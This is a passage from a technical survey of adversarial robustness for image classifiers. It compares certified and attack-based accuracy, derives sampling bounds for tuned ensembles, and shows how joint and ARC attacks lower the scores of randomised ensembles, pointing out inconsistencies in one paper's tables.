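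Single networks with better training have since outperformed these ensembles. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) certify 98.53% of MNIST images at the same limit with one seven-layer network.

Jonas and Evans's method does not handle ensembles that choose members at random, such as those of Mahmood and colleagues, but a simple bound exists for ensembles that draw one defence at a time. A defence with a proof for a picture labels it correctly whatever the attacker does, so the ensemble's worst-case accuracy is at least Σ λ(d) · C(d), where λ(d) is the probability of drawing defence d and C(d) is that defence's certified accuracy. This bound does not depend on any list of attacks. For Mahmood and colleagues' ensembles it would probably be close to zero, though, because they give much of the probability to adversarially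 trained networks, and current verifiers can prove very little about those networks.

### The interval between proof and attack

A network's worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attacks anyone has run. Melis and colleagues measured both accuracies for two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained the "teacher" with standard adversarial training, and the "student" to match the teacher's predictions while keeping its interval bounds tight.

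| Network on CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| Teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |

The student's worst-case accuracy is known to within one percentage point, while the teacher's could be almost anything from zero to 42%. The teacher's zero is a rough figure because it comes from running the verifier on ten pictures, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and proving none of them safe. A verifier that could prove one picture in five safe would still prove none out of ten about one time in nine.

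*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls certificates sound but not complete, because a picture without a certificate may still be safe. The teacher's interval is therefore wide at least partly because the proofs are loose. Weak attacks also widen an interval by raising its upper end, as AutoAttack did for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere".

For the student, the proofs show that AutoAttack missed successful alterations on less than 1% of the test pictures. No proof is available to check the teacher. If the attack works as well on the teacher, the teacher's worst-case accuracy is near 42%. But it may work less well, because training for tight bounds could have made the student easier to attack.

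The gap is much wider across the field. The student's 35.84% is the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for a ReLU network at this limit, but SortNet, a specialised network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, reaches 40.39%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting.

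At the other end, the best RobustBench figure that adapted attacks have left standing is the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

SortNet guarantees a worst-case accuracy of at least 40.39%, and known attacks reduce the accuracy of every network on the leaderboard to 73.71% or less. The best worst-case accuracy among these networks therefore lies between the two figures. Better attacks could narrow this 33-point gap by lowering the upper bound, and better proofs could narrow it by raising the lower bound. Because the figures come from different networks, they are not a pair of bounds on the worst-case accuracy of either one.

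### What a certificate leaves out, and what it costs

A certificate covers only its perturbation set, and real attackers may not stay inside it. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual limits are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of an image. Accuracy under attack has the same limitation when the attacks stay within those limits, so this is hardly a reason to prefer testing. Researchers can also prove robustness to other kinds of change. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text classifiers that covers a given number of edits to the input.

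Cullen and colleagues object mainly that a certificate proves a label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would get a certificate for every picture. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct labels, but when a system is in use, the correct labels aren't known.

A certificate is still informative for a picture that may already have been attacked, provided the attacker stayed within the limit on changes. If the certified radius is at least as large as that limit, the original picture lies within the radius and would have received the same label. An attacker who exceeds the limit can push a picture so far into the wrong class that the wrong label is certified. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They also advise keeping certificates private, since an attacker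 can use them to work out where not to search.

Making a network certifiable lowers its clean accuracy. SortNet labels only 54.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.68% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and few users would accept accuracy that low. Empirical defences also lower clean accuracy, but by less. Bunzel (2026) finds in *VanillaBench* that the 98 robust networks on this leaderboard average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best undefended network.

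The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the certificate covers a smaller set of perturbations. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report a Lipschitz-bounded network with 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% for L2 changes of up to 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% for changes up to three times that size. Both perturbation sets are far smaller than the one in the SortNet comparison, so the result makes certification practical against small changes but does not close the gap at the usual L∞ limit.

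Computing cost used to be a strong objection. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, although a prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. Newer methods are faster:

- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies from a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.
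- *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times faster than those that clean pictures with an image-generating model, though some of the slower methods still do better on ImageNet.
- Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy kept rising with size.

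Larger networks have not removed the trade-off between speed and strength. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' largest network has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, while smoothing had reached 37% in 2019. The newer network's guarantee avoids the small chance of error that smoothing's carries for each picture, but about 15 percentage points is a lot of certified accuracy to give up for certainty and speed. Lipschitz methods are also hard to apply to transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, which matters for ensembles that rely on vision transformers for variety.

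A proof also depends on the software that carries it out. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), Tobler found that one published certifier approved any output in which all the classes had equal scores. An image with such an output lies exactly on the decision boundary, where the smallest change can alter the label, and an attacker with the weights can find one by ordinary gradient search. Brau and colleagues warn of a subtler error in several methods, which estimate the Lipschitz constant by a procedure that approaches it from below. Stopping early makes the constant too small and therefore the certified radius too large. As a remedy, Tobler wrote a new certifier and proved the program correct with Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs.

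## What more samples can and cannot settle

The r* of a tuned ensemble and the radius of a smoothing certificate both come from random samples, so larger samples make both more precise. "More samples" can mean more test pictures per attack in the payoff matrix (N, which was 800 in the experiments of Mahmood and colleagues), more noisy copies of one picture in a smoothing certificate (n, typically 100,000), or more attacks on the list (28 for CIFAR-10 in 2022 and 64 in 2025). Each reduces a different uncertainty, so adding pictures can't make up for a missing attack.

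### How wrong a payoff matrix can be

Each entry in the payoff matrix is an average over N pictures. If the pictures are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of numbers between 0 and 1, limits the error. The chance that an entry differs from its true value by more than Δ is at most 2e^(−2NΔ²). A matrix for |D| defences and |A| attacks has |A||D| entries, so the chance that any of them is off by more than Δ is at most |A||D| times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for Δ gives

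Δ = √( ln(2|A||D|/δ) / (2N) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry is then within Δ of its true value, and so is r*. An ensemble's accuracy under one attack is a weighted average of entries, with weights that add up to 1. If every entry is within Δ of its true value, so is the average, and so is the lowest such average over the list of attacks. This holds for every choice of weights, so it also holds for r*, the best lowest accuracy that any weights can reach.

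The argument also covers the weights that the linear program picks, even though it uses the same pictures to pick them. On new pictures, the true lowest accuracy of these weights over the list is at least the computed r* minus Δ, and it is within 2Δ of the best possible.

The table gives Δ for the seven defences and 28 attacks of the 2022 experiment, with δ = 0.05. For comparison, it gives the standard error, or typical random error, of a single entry with a true accuracy of 50%.

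| Pictures per attack (N) | Δ, all 196 entries at once | Standard error of one entry |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 17.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 800 | 7.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |

The last row would use the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Reducing Δ to one point would take about 45,000 images, because halving Δ requires four times as many. The actual errors are usually much smaller than Δ, because Δ has to hold for all the entries at once and assumes that each is as noisy as possible.

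Adding attacks to the list barely changes Δ, because the number of attacks appears only inside a logarithm. Δ at N = 800 is 7.9 points for the 64 attacks and eight defences in the 2025 experiment. Counting all 255 possible voting groups as separate defences raises it to 9.1 points.

### An attack that is not on the list

For an attack b that is missing from the list, the drop from r* to the ensemble's accuracy has two parts:

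r* − (accuracy under b) = [r* − (true lowest accuracy over the list)] + [(true lowest accuracy over the list) − (accuracy under b)]

The left-hand bracket is sampling error, which lies between −Δ and Δ and shrinks as N grows. The right-hand bracket doesn't depend on the sample size once the weights are fixed.

In the two-defence game from earlier, leaving APGD(VF) off the list gave an r* of 81% but an accuracy of 29.5% under that attack. Testing on 10,000 pictures instead of 800 would have made the 81% estimate more precise, but the drop would still have been about 51 points.

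This affects how a defender should divide a fixed number of altered pictures among attacks. The 2022 matrix took 22,400 altered pictures, with 800 for each of 28 attacks. The same number would cover 56 attacks with 400 pictures each, but Δ would rise from 7.5 to 11 points, and the standard error of an entry from 1.8 to 2.5. That modest loss of precision is worth accepting if the new attacks include one that the ensemble handles badly. In the two-defence game, for example, adding APGD(VF) to the list lowered r* from 81% to 59.5%. If the 28 new attacks were near-copies of the old ones, though, the defender would lose precision and learn almost nothing.

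### Tuning on as few as 150 pictures

Mahmood and colleagues tested in 2022 how many pictures tuning needs in practice. They used CIFAR-10 ensembles in which groups of up to five defences average their probabilities, and tuned them with values of N up to 800. They compared r* with the accuracy on 200 held-out pictures per attack. The results were averaged over three trials, and the two figures differed by 1.73 percentage points on average across all values of N. They conclude that N can be as low as 150, which would avoid most of the computation needed to run dozens of attacks.

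The bound allows an error of 17 points at that size, or almost 20 if the voting groups count as separate defences, so tuning worked much better than the theory guarantees. One likely reason is that the entries in this matrix range from 0% to 94%, so an error of a few points seldom changes which defence is good against which attack. Small errors in the weights also have little effect on the guaranteed accuracy. In the two-defence game, giving the ResNet 65% of the weight instead of the ideal 69.8% lowers it by about two points.

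However, if tuning on 150 pictures instead of 800 had lowered accuracy by a point or two, the study would probably have missed it. An accuracy of around 60% measured on 200 pictures has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging three independent measurements reduces this to two points, which makes the average size of the error about 1.6 points. The observed 1.73 is therefore roughly what the randomness of the test pictures alone would produce.

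Close agreement between r* and the test score does not show that the weights are good. An ensemble with random weights would probably also score about the same on 200 new pictures as on the first 800.

Mahmood and colleagues doubt that so few pictures would be enough for datasets with more classes, such as ImageNet or even CIFAR-100. The 2025 version keeps the split of 800 and 200 but includes no new study of sample size. The bound gives no reason to expect a difference, since Δ doesn't depend on the number of classes. But accuracy is usually lower when there are more classes, and the defences may score closer together, so an error of the same size could matter more. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so the balanced test set has just one picture per class and can't show whether the ensemble is especially weak on some of them.

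The same arithmetic applies to the 2025 results. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues reported 88% accuracy under attack for the ensemble with a detector and 70% for the best single network. Chance doesn't explain this 18-point gain, because its standard error is about four points. On Tiny ImageNet, the best ensemble without a detector beat the single network by about two points on the W-Robust score, but the standard error is also about two points, so the true gain may well be zero.

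### Why r* tends to exceed the test score

Random errors don't cancel out here, because the program picks the weights that score best while the test uses the attack that scores worst. Suppose two defences both have a true accuracy of 60% under each of two attacks. On the tuning pictures, the first happens to score 64% and 62%, and the second 58% and 57%. The program gives all the weight to the first defence and reports an r* of 62%. On new pictures, that defence scores 63% under one attack and 58% under the other, so the tester reports 58%.

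The true figure was 60% throughout. Choosing the best weights inflated r*, and taking the lowest of several noisy scores deflated the test figure. The biases point in opposite directions, but they act on different numbers, so both widen the gap. (r* is also the lowest of several noisy averages, which pulls it down, so it can end up on either side of the true value. On average over many repetitions, though, it cannot be lower than a test score based on the same number of new pictures or fewer.)

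Tuning makes the deflation worse by creating ties. As long as one attack is more damaging than the rest, the program can usually shift some weight to improve accuracy under it, so it tends to stop when several attacks are equally damaging. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 mixture of single defences, expected accuracy is between 57.2% and 57.3% under four of the 28 attacks. If their test scores had independent errors of 3.5 points, the lowest of the four scores would be 3.6 points too low on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the attacks start from the same pictures and their errors should be partly correlated.

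The 2022 version lists r* and a test score for 14 tuned CIFAR-10 ensembles. The value of r* is higher than the test score for eight ensembles, lower for three and equal for three. On average, it is 0.8 points higher.

| Tuned ensemble on CIFAR-10 | r* | Lowest test score | r* minus test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defence at a time | 57.2% | 54.0% | +3.2 |
| Groups of up to two, one vote each | 60.0% | 56.0% | +4.0 |
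| Groups of up to five, averaging | 61.8% | 60.0% | +1.8 |
| Groups of up to three, averaging | 61.3% | 61.5% | −0.2 |
| Groups of up to four, one vote each | 62.1% | 62.5% | −0.4 |
| Groups of up to five, one vote each | 62.3% | 63.5% | −1.2 |

The test score is higher in the last three rows, which the two biases can't explain. Chance variation in the sample of 200 test pictures can explain it, since even a gap of 1.2 points is only about a third of a standard error.

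The scores are also noisy, as repeated figures for one kind of ensemble show. When the ensemble uses one defence at a time, the voting rule makes no difference, yet the 2022 version reports a lowest test score of 54% under one rule, 56% under the other, and 57% in a separate table. The ensemble draws its defence at random, so a second run on the same pictures could easily give a different score.

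That version's main result, a gain of 13.5 points over the best single defence, uses the 63.5% in the bottom row, which is the highest of the 14 test scores. Picking the highest score adds another upward bias, but it makes little difference here, since using r* instead gives a gain of 12.3 points.

### A guarantee that contradicts its own tables

Sampling error cannot explain the mismatch noted earlier in the 2022 Tiny ImageNet tables. Mahmood and colleagues list an r* of 36.9% for the mixture that draws one defence at a time, which is far above the value calculated from their own payoff matrix and weights.

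The weights are 15.2% for the classifier with one random transformation, 44.3% for the one with five, 24.3% for the adversarially trained vision transformer, and 16.2% for a defence that combines a vision transformer with another large network. One of the ten attacks is aimed at the classifier with five transformations and averages its gradients over many random draws. Under this attack, the four defences keep 20.75%, 10.62%, 29.88% and 62.38% accuracy. The mixture's expected accuracy is therefore

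0.152 × 20.75 + 0.443 × 10.62 + 0.243 × 29.88 + 0.162 × 62.38 = 25.2.

Three other attacks give the same figure to within a tenth of a point, and none gives a lower one. By this recomputation, the mixture guarantees about 25.2%.

Different weights could not have reached the listed figure either. Against the attacker's best mixture of attacks, which the paper also reports, the four defences average 25.0%, 26.9%, 26.4% and 19.2%. No combination of them can do better against that mixture than its best member, so r* cannot exceed 26.9% for this matrix.

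The mixture's lowest held-out score was 20.5%. This is 4.7 points below the recomputed value, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. It is also more than 16 points below the listed r*.

Other figures for this dataset don't fit together:

- Under the attack aimed at the vision transformer alone, the matrix and weights give 25.3%, but the held-out score is 44%. That is a gap of about six standard errors, so the test may have used other weights or a different version of one of the defences.
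- The listed r* falls from 42.1% to 32% when the limit on the size of averaging groups rises from three to four. A higher limit only adds options, so r* should never fall when the matrix stays the same.
- The text reports 44.5% accuracy under attack for the best ensemble, but the highest test score in the detailed table is 43%.

The problem seems to be confined to the Tiny ImageNet tables, since the printed CIFAR-10 weights do give the stated r*.

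### Noisy copies in a certificate

In randomised smoothing, the number of noisy copies limits how large a certified radius can be, however good the classifier is. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the most common label's probability under noise of strength σ. In the best case, all n copies get that label. If the label's true probability were q, this would happen with probability qⁿ. At an error rate of 0.001, the test can rule out only values of q for which qⁿ is below 0.001, so the highest possible lower bound is p = 0.001^(1/n).

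| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

An L2 certificate must have a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius takes at least about 27,000 noisy copies of the image, all given the same label, so 1,000 copies are never enough.

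The returns diminish quickly. A million copies would raise the largest radius only to 4.35σ. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture would take about 18 minutes instead of 110 seconds.

When the classifier gives different labels to the noisy copies, drawing more copies soon adds little to the radius. In the earlier example, it labelled about 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", which gave a radius of 0.64. With the same share of correct labels, the radius would have been about 0.57 from 1,000 copies and would be 0.65 from unlimited copies. A much larger radius would require a classifier that labels more noisy copies correctly.

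Certified accuracy also depends on N, because it is the share of N test pictures that have a certificate and the right label. A certified accuracy of 50% measured on 500 pictures has a standard error of 2.2 points. Each picture also has a 0.1% chance of error, so up to about ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong. The length of the attack list does not affect certified accuracy.

### What learning theory adds

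The bound for the payoff matrix assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every picture. With 28 attacks and 800 pictures, an attacker who can choose a different listed attack for each picture has 28^800 options. Putting that number into the formula gives a Δ of more than 100 points.

Feige, Mansour and Schapire avoid this problem by counting the defender's options instead. In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (2015), each input has at most m corrupted versions, all known to the learner, and the adversary picks one after seeing the input. For a listed set of attacks, the corrupted versions are the pictures that the attacks produce, so m is 28 or 64. Ada-GaME, the variant of Mahmood and colleagues' method for attackers who choose an attack separately for each picture, minimises the same kind of error.

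For a given mixture of classifiers, each picture has a single worst-case error, the highest among its corrupted versions. If the mixture is fixed before the pictures are sampled, the usual sampling bounds for an average apply to these errors. A random sample of 200 new pictures is then enough to estimate the average worst-case error to within 9.6 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the list has five attacks or 5,000.

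The harder part is to cover every mixture that the learner might choose after looking at the sample. For a finite set H of classifiers, Feige and colleagues prove that a sample of

(1/ε⁴) · log(|H|/δ)

pictures is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the sample and the error on future pictures then differ by no more than ε. This holds for every equal-weight average of classifiers from H, and such averages can approximate any mixture if they may include a classifier more than once. The theorem supports what Mahmood and colleagues' held-out pictures are meant to check: weights that do well on enough pictures will also do well on new ones, as long as the attacks stay the same.

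With seven classifiers, ε of five points and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a required sample of about 790,000 pictures, compared with 1,800 from the simpler bound for an attacker who uses one attack throughout.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, reduced the sample size's dependence on the error ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². Halving the error then takes four times as many pictures instead of 16 times. Their result also covers infinite classes of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. In exchange, the sample has to grow with the number of corruptions k, roughly in proportion to k log k.

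That may be tolerable for a list of 64 attacks, but not for the whole perturbation set of a CIFAR-10 picture, which can contain about 10^3,780 versions. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives a bound that depends on that number only through a power of its natural logarithm, which is about 8,700. The thesis suggests that this dependence may be harmless. It can be removed if some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack, but the general case remains open in the thesis.

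All of these theorems are about generalising from some images to others while the set of permitted corruptions stays the same. If an attacker corrupts an image in a way outside that set, the theorem's worst-case error doesn't include it, and a larger sample doesn't change that.

Extra pictures can also be used for training, which changes the classifiers instead of just measuring them better. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show that learning a robust classifier can take significantly more examples than learning an ordinary one. They prove this for a simple model of the data, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier, and find a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections. They suggest that this need for data partly explains why robust training is so difficult.

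Later results fit this explanation. The best single network in the 2025 experiment and the one at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list were both trained on extra AI-generated images. Both also differ from older networks in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole improvement. But more training data doesn't reliably help against unfamiliar attacks, since it left the worst case in *MultiRobustBench* about the same.

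*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) doesn't assume that the learner knows what the attacker may do. The learner must find this out by interacting with an attacker, and the paper counts these interactions as well as the training examples. For a tuned ensemble, the nearest equivalent is to let someone attack the finished ensemble, add each successful attack to the payoff matrix and solve the program again. The number of rounds this takes depends on how many different ways the ensemble can be fooled, and increasing N doesn't reduce it.

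## Why a tuned ensemble loses accuracy on unseen attacks

The two-defence mixture worked out earlier uses the ResNet (RF) with probability 0.698 and the vision transformer (VF) otherwise. It was tuned only against APGD(RF) and APGD(VF), and its accuracy under those attacks, r*, is 59.5%. The payoff matrix that Mahmood and colleagues published in 2022 includes 26 more attacks, so the mixture's accuracy under each of them can be calculated from the matrix.

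### The same mixture under 26 other attacks

The mixture's accuracy stays above 59.5% on 25 of the 26 attacks. The mildest attack, MIME(B1), leaves it at 87.3%. MIME(B1) targets the classifier that applies one random transformation to each picture, and was not made to fool RF or VF. MIME repeats the gradient step, averaging the gradient over several random draws of the target's transformations.

The exception is S(RF,VF), a joint attack that looks for one alteration to fool both members. It leaves the mixture at

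0.698 × 57.13 + 0.302 × 39.25 = 51.7%.

| Attack | Used in tuning | RF alone | VF alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD(RF) | Yes | 50.25% | 81.00% | 59.5% |
| APGD(VF) | Yes | 72.50% | 29.50% | 59.5% |
| MIME(B1) | No | 84.38% | 94.00% | 87.3% |
| S(RF,SB), on RF and a spiking network | No | 55.75% | 82.37% | 63.8% |
| S(RF,VF) | No | 57.13% | 39.25% | 51.7% |

The mixture does worse than RF alone under the joint attack. RF's lowest score on any attack is 50.25%, so the mixture's lead in lowest score over the best single defence shrinks from 9.3 percentage points to 1.5.

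A tester who held out one of the 26 attacks at random would have had a 25 in 26 chance of seeing no loss. Averaging over all 26 would also have hidden the loss, because the mixture's average is 79.4%.

The full game with seven defences has the same problem. The attacker's best mixture uses only four of the 28 attacks, with 61.8% of the probability on S(RF,VF). Dropping any one of the other 24 would change neither the weights nor r*, and the ensemble would still score at least r* under the dropped attack. A leave-one-out test would therefore find no loss in 24 of the 28 cases. The held-out score depends mostly on which attack the tester holds out.

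### Weights that fit the gaps in a list

VF got 30% of the weight because it keeps 81% accuracy under the one listed attack that badly hurts RF. No listed attack hurt both, and the linear program fully exploited this. Putting S(RF,VF) on the list adds a third constraint. Accuracy under this attack is 39.25 + 17.88p, where p is the probability of using RF. The lowest accuracy across the listed attacks is now highest where 81 − 30.75p = 39.25 + 17.88p, which gives p = 0.859 and r* = 54.6%. VF's share falls from 30% to 14%.

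About 2.9 points of the original 7.8-point drop came from weights that suited the shorter list of attacks, and solving the program again recovers them. The other 4.9 points are lost whatever the weights, because no mixture of RF and VF keeps more than 54.6% accuracy under all three attacks.

The loss can be larger with more defences. If the list had contained only the seven attacks on single defences, the program would have put 62% of the weight on RF, 30% on the classifier with five random transformations (B5) and 8% on VF, with an r* of 63.8%. This ensemble's accuracy stays above 63.8% under 18 of the 21 joint attacks left out. But the attack on RF and B5, the two members with the most weight, cuts it to 54.6%, about nine points below r*. The best weights for the full list give 57.3%.

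Tuning is still worth doing in these examples, even though the tuned mixture loses more accuracy when the joint attack appears. An even split between RF and VF loses only 2.8 points because it wasn't tuned, but its accuracy is then 48.2%, below the tuned mixture's 51.7%.

### Alterations that fool several members at once

The joint attack blends its targets' gradients and adjusts the blending weights as it runs. Mahmood and colleagues ran it for 40 steps and APGD for 20, so some of the joint attack's success may come from a longer search.

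The joint attack is less effective against each member than the attack made for that member. RF keeps 57.13% accuracy under the joint attack and 50.25% under its own, while VF keeps 39.25% and 29.5%. The joint attack hurts the mixture more because one member no longer reliably does well when the other does badly.

The attack also lowers the accuracy of defences it did not target. Under S(RF,VF), the best of the seven defences keeps only 63% accuracy, whereas the best defence under each of the other 27 attacks keeps at least 72.5%.

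Attacking an ensemble's members jointly can succeed more often than attacking each one separately. Mahmood and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025 on a pair of undefended networks, using whichever of the two separate attacks worked on each picture. The success rate of MAGE-D, their joint attack for detectors, was 14.4 percentage points higher than that of the separate attacks when the networks voted, and 24.4 points higher when they could also answer "adversarial". Some pictures evidently have alterations that fool both networks, which an attack on either one alone is unlikely to find.

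### A different attack for each picture

r* assumes that the attacker doesn't tailor the choice of attack to the picture. An attacker who chooses per picture always does at least as well as one who doesn't, but the payoff matrix can't show how much better, because it records only averages. Take two defences and ten pictures, where attack A fools only the first defence, on pictures 1 to 5, and attack B fools only the second, on five pictures. An even mixture keeps 75% under either attack. If B works on pictures 1 to 5 as well, choosing per picture gains the attacker nothing. If B works on pictures 6 to 10, every picture has an attack that succeeds half the time, and accuracy falls to 50%. The payoff matrix is the same in both cases.

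For the mixture of RF and VF, the four accuracies used in tuning are compatible with a per-picture accuracy of about 25% to 51%, depending on which pictures each attack fools. Even 51% is almost nine points below r*, although this attacker uses only the attacks included in tuning.

Ada-GaME, the variant that Mahmood and colleagues built for this attacker, keeps a separate table R^i for each picture i. Its entries give each defence's probability of labelling the picture correctly after each attack. The weights λ then minimise

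(1/N) Σ max over k of [1 − R^i λ]_k,

summing over the N pictures, where k runs over the attacks. For a given picture and attack, the error in brackets is linear in λ. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, and so is an average of convex functions. The problem therefore has no false minimum, meaning a point that is best among its neighbours but not overall.

Mahmood and colleagues search for the minimum with gradient steps and stop when no step size improves the result, usually in fewer than ten rounds. This kind of search can get stuck on the sharp creases of a function built from maxima, so their weights may fall short of the best available. Rewriting the problem as a linear program with one extra unknown per picture would allow an exact solution. With 800 pictures and 64 attacks, the program would have 51,200 inequalities, which ordinary software can handle.

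The best W-Robust score, the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, falls considerably against this attacker, even though Ada-GaME tunes the weights for it:

| Best ensemble, with detector | One attack for all pictures | Strongest attack per picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.55% | 76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.60% | 46.75% |

If clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 89%, accuracy under attack, counting refusals as successes, must have fallen from 88% to about 63%.

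The tuned ensemble still beats the best equal-weight ensemble on CIFAR-10 by 18.45 points. On Tiny ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues report a gain of 12.1 points, but their best equal-weight ensemble scored 38.05%, which makes the gain 8.7 points. The larger figure seems to come from a comparison with the weaker of two equal-weight ensembles. Without the detector, the tuned ensembles on Tiny ImageNet scored below 38.05%, even though the search could have chosen equal weights. The search may have got stuck, or it may have sacrificed clean accuracy, which its objective does not include.

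They left single defences out of this comparison, saying that researchers don't usually test them against such an attacker. The omission matters because a single network may well be the better defence here. On CIFAR-10, the best one scored 83.15% against one attack at a time, with about 70% accuracy under attack. An attacker choosing the attack for each picture would have to cut that 70% to below 56% before the ensemble's 76% was the better score. Carlini and co-authors observed that the per-picture figure is often close to the figure for the single worst attack, which suggests a smaller drop.

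Voting helps more against this attacker. Allowing groups of up to eight defences, with one vote each, instead of single defences raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 points in the ordinary game and by 9.9 points in this one. Drawing one defence at random gives the attacker a chance of success on any picture where some member is weak, whereas a vote can still be correct when one member is weak.

### Weak attacks in the tuning list

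An attack can be on the list and still leave the defence untested, if it searches badly. The program then gives too much weight to the defences against which it fails. Mahmood and colleagues measured how far accuracy can depend on the attack for defences that make random choices:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | APGD | MIME, lighter setting | MIME, heavier setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random transformations | 47.7% | 15.5% | 8.22% |
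| Ten random transformations | 70.8% | 43.2% | 23.2% |
| Trash is Treasure, with a transformer | 68.2% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The last defence deliberately runs an attack on one network and passes the altered picture to another, which gives the answer.

An ensemble of RF and the classifier with ten transformations shows how this affects the weights. Transfer tests suggest that RF keeps about 83% accuracy under an attack on the classifier, and that the classifier keeps about 82% under an attack on RF, which reduces RF's own accuracy to 52%. If the tester uses APGD against the classifier and records 70.8%, the program gives the classifier 73% of the weight and reports an r* of about 74%. Under the heavier version of MIME, the same mixture keeps about 39%, well below RF alone. If tuning had included the heavier attack, the classifier would have received 35% of the weight and the mixture would have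 kept about 62%.

The actual 2022 list avoided the worst of this by using MIME on every randomised defence, but at a setting close to the lighter one. Its joint attacks averaged the gradient over only four random draws. Since B5 has 16% of the weight in that ensemble, every ten points that a better search took from B5 would take 1.6 points from the ensemble under that attack.

### When the usual attack misses a random ensemble

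The earlier reversal of Pinot and co-authors' result is an example of this. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* rebuilt their mixtures from two networks, the first given ordinary adversarial training and the second trained on images altered to fool the first. The paper tried many mixing probabilities and kept the one that did best under the usual attack. The first network's probability was always close to 0.9. The paper then ran its own attack, ARC, on the same mixtures.

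| Network and dataset, L∞ attacks | Single network | Random ensemble, usual attack | Random ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| Wide ResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and type of limit that the paper tried, the ensemble beat the single network under the usual attack but scored lower than it under ARC. In the ResNet-20 test on CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose second network was always wrong would have scored about 0.9 × 45.66 = 41.1%, so the second network apparently contributed nothing. Under ARC, the best mixing probability was 1, which means using the first network alone.

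The usual attack accounted for the ensemble's randomness by following the gradient of the members' average loss. But the average loss can be high at a point where every member is still right. For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers, and the attacker can change it by an L2 distance of at most 1. Raising the first number by 0.9 reaches one classifier's boundary, and raising the second by 0.9 reaches the other's. The averaged gradient points diagonally, so the attack raises both numbers by about 0.71 and crosses neither boundary. Raising only the first number by 1 would have fooled one classifier and halved the ensemble's accuracy on this image.

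Searching harder for the highest loss doesn't help the attack. With the standard logistic loss, the two losses add up to 1.20 at the diagonal point and 1.09 at (1, 0), so even a perfect search would pick the harmless alteration at the diagonal point. The experiments fit this, since the ensemble's accuracy was slightly higher, at 62.95%, when the usual attack started from ten random points instead of one fixed point.

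ARC takes the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the alteration so far. It keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, the paper proves that ARC always finds an alteration that fools at least one member, if one exists within the limit and all members started out correct. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, so the accuracies measured with ARC may still be too high.

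The paper also tested three networks trained so that attacks on one would not transfer to the others. Each kept about 87% accuracy under attacks on the other two and almost none under attacks on itself. If an attack could fool only the network it targeted and any others it transferred to, choosing one of the three at random with equal probability would keep about 58% accuracy. This random choice actually kept 43.36% under the usual attack and 14.88% under ARC. Despite the low transfer, a single alteration made by ARC therefore fooled more than two and a half of the three networks on average.

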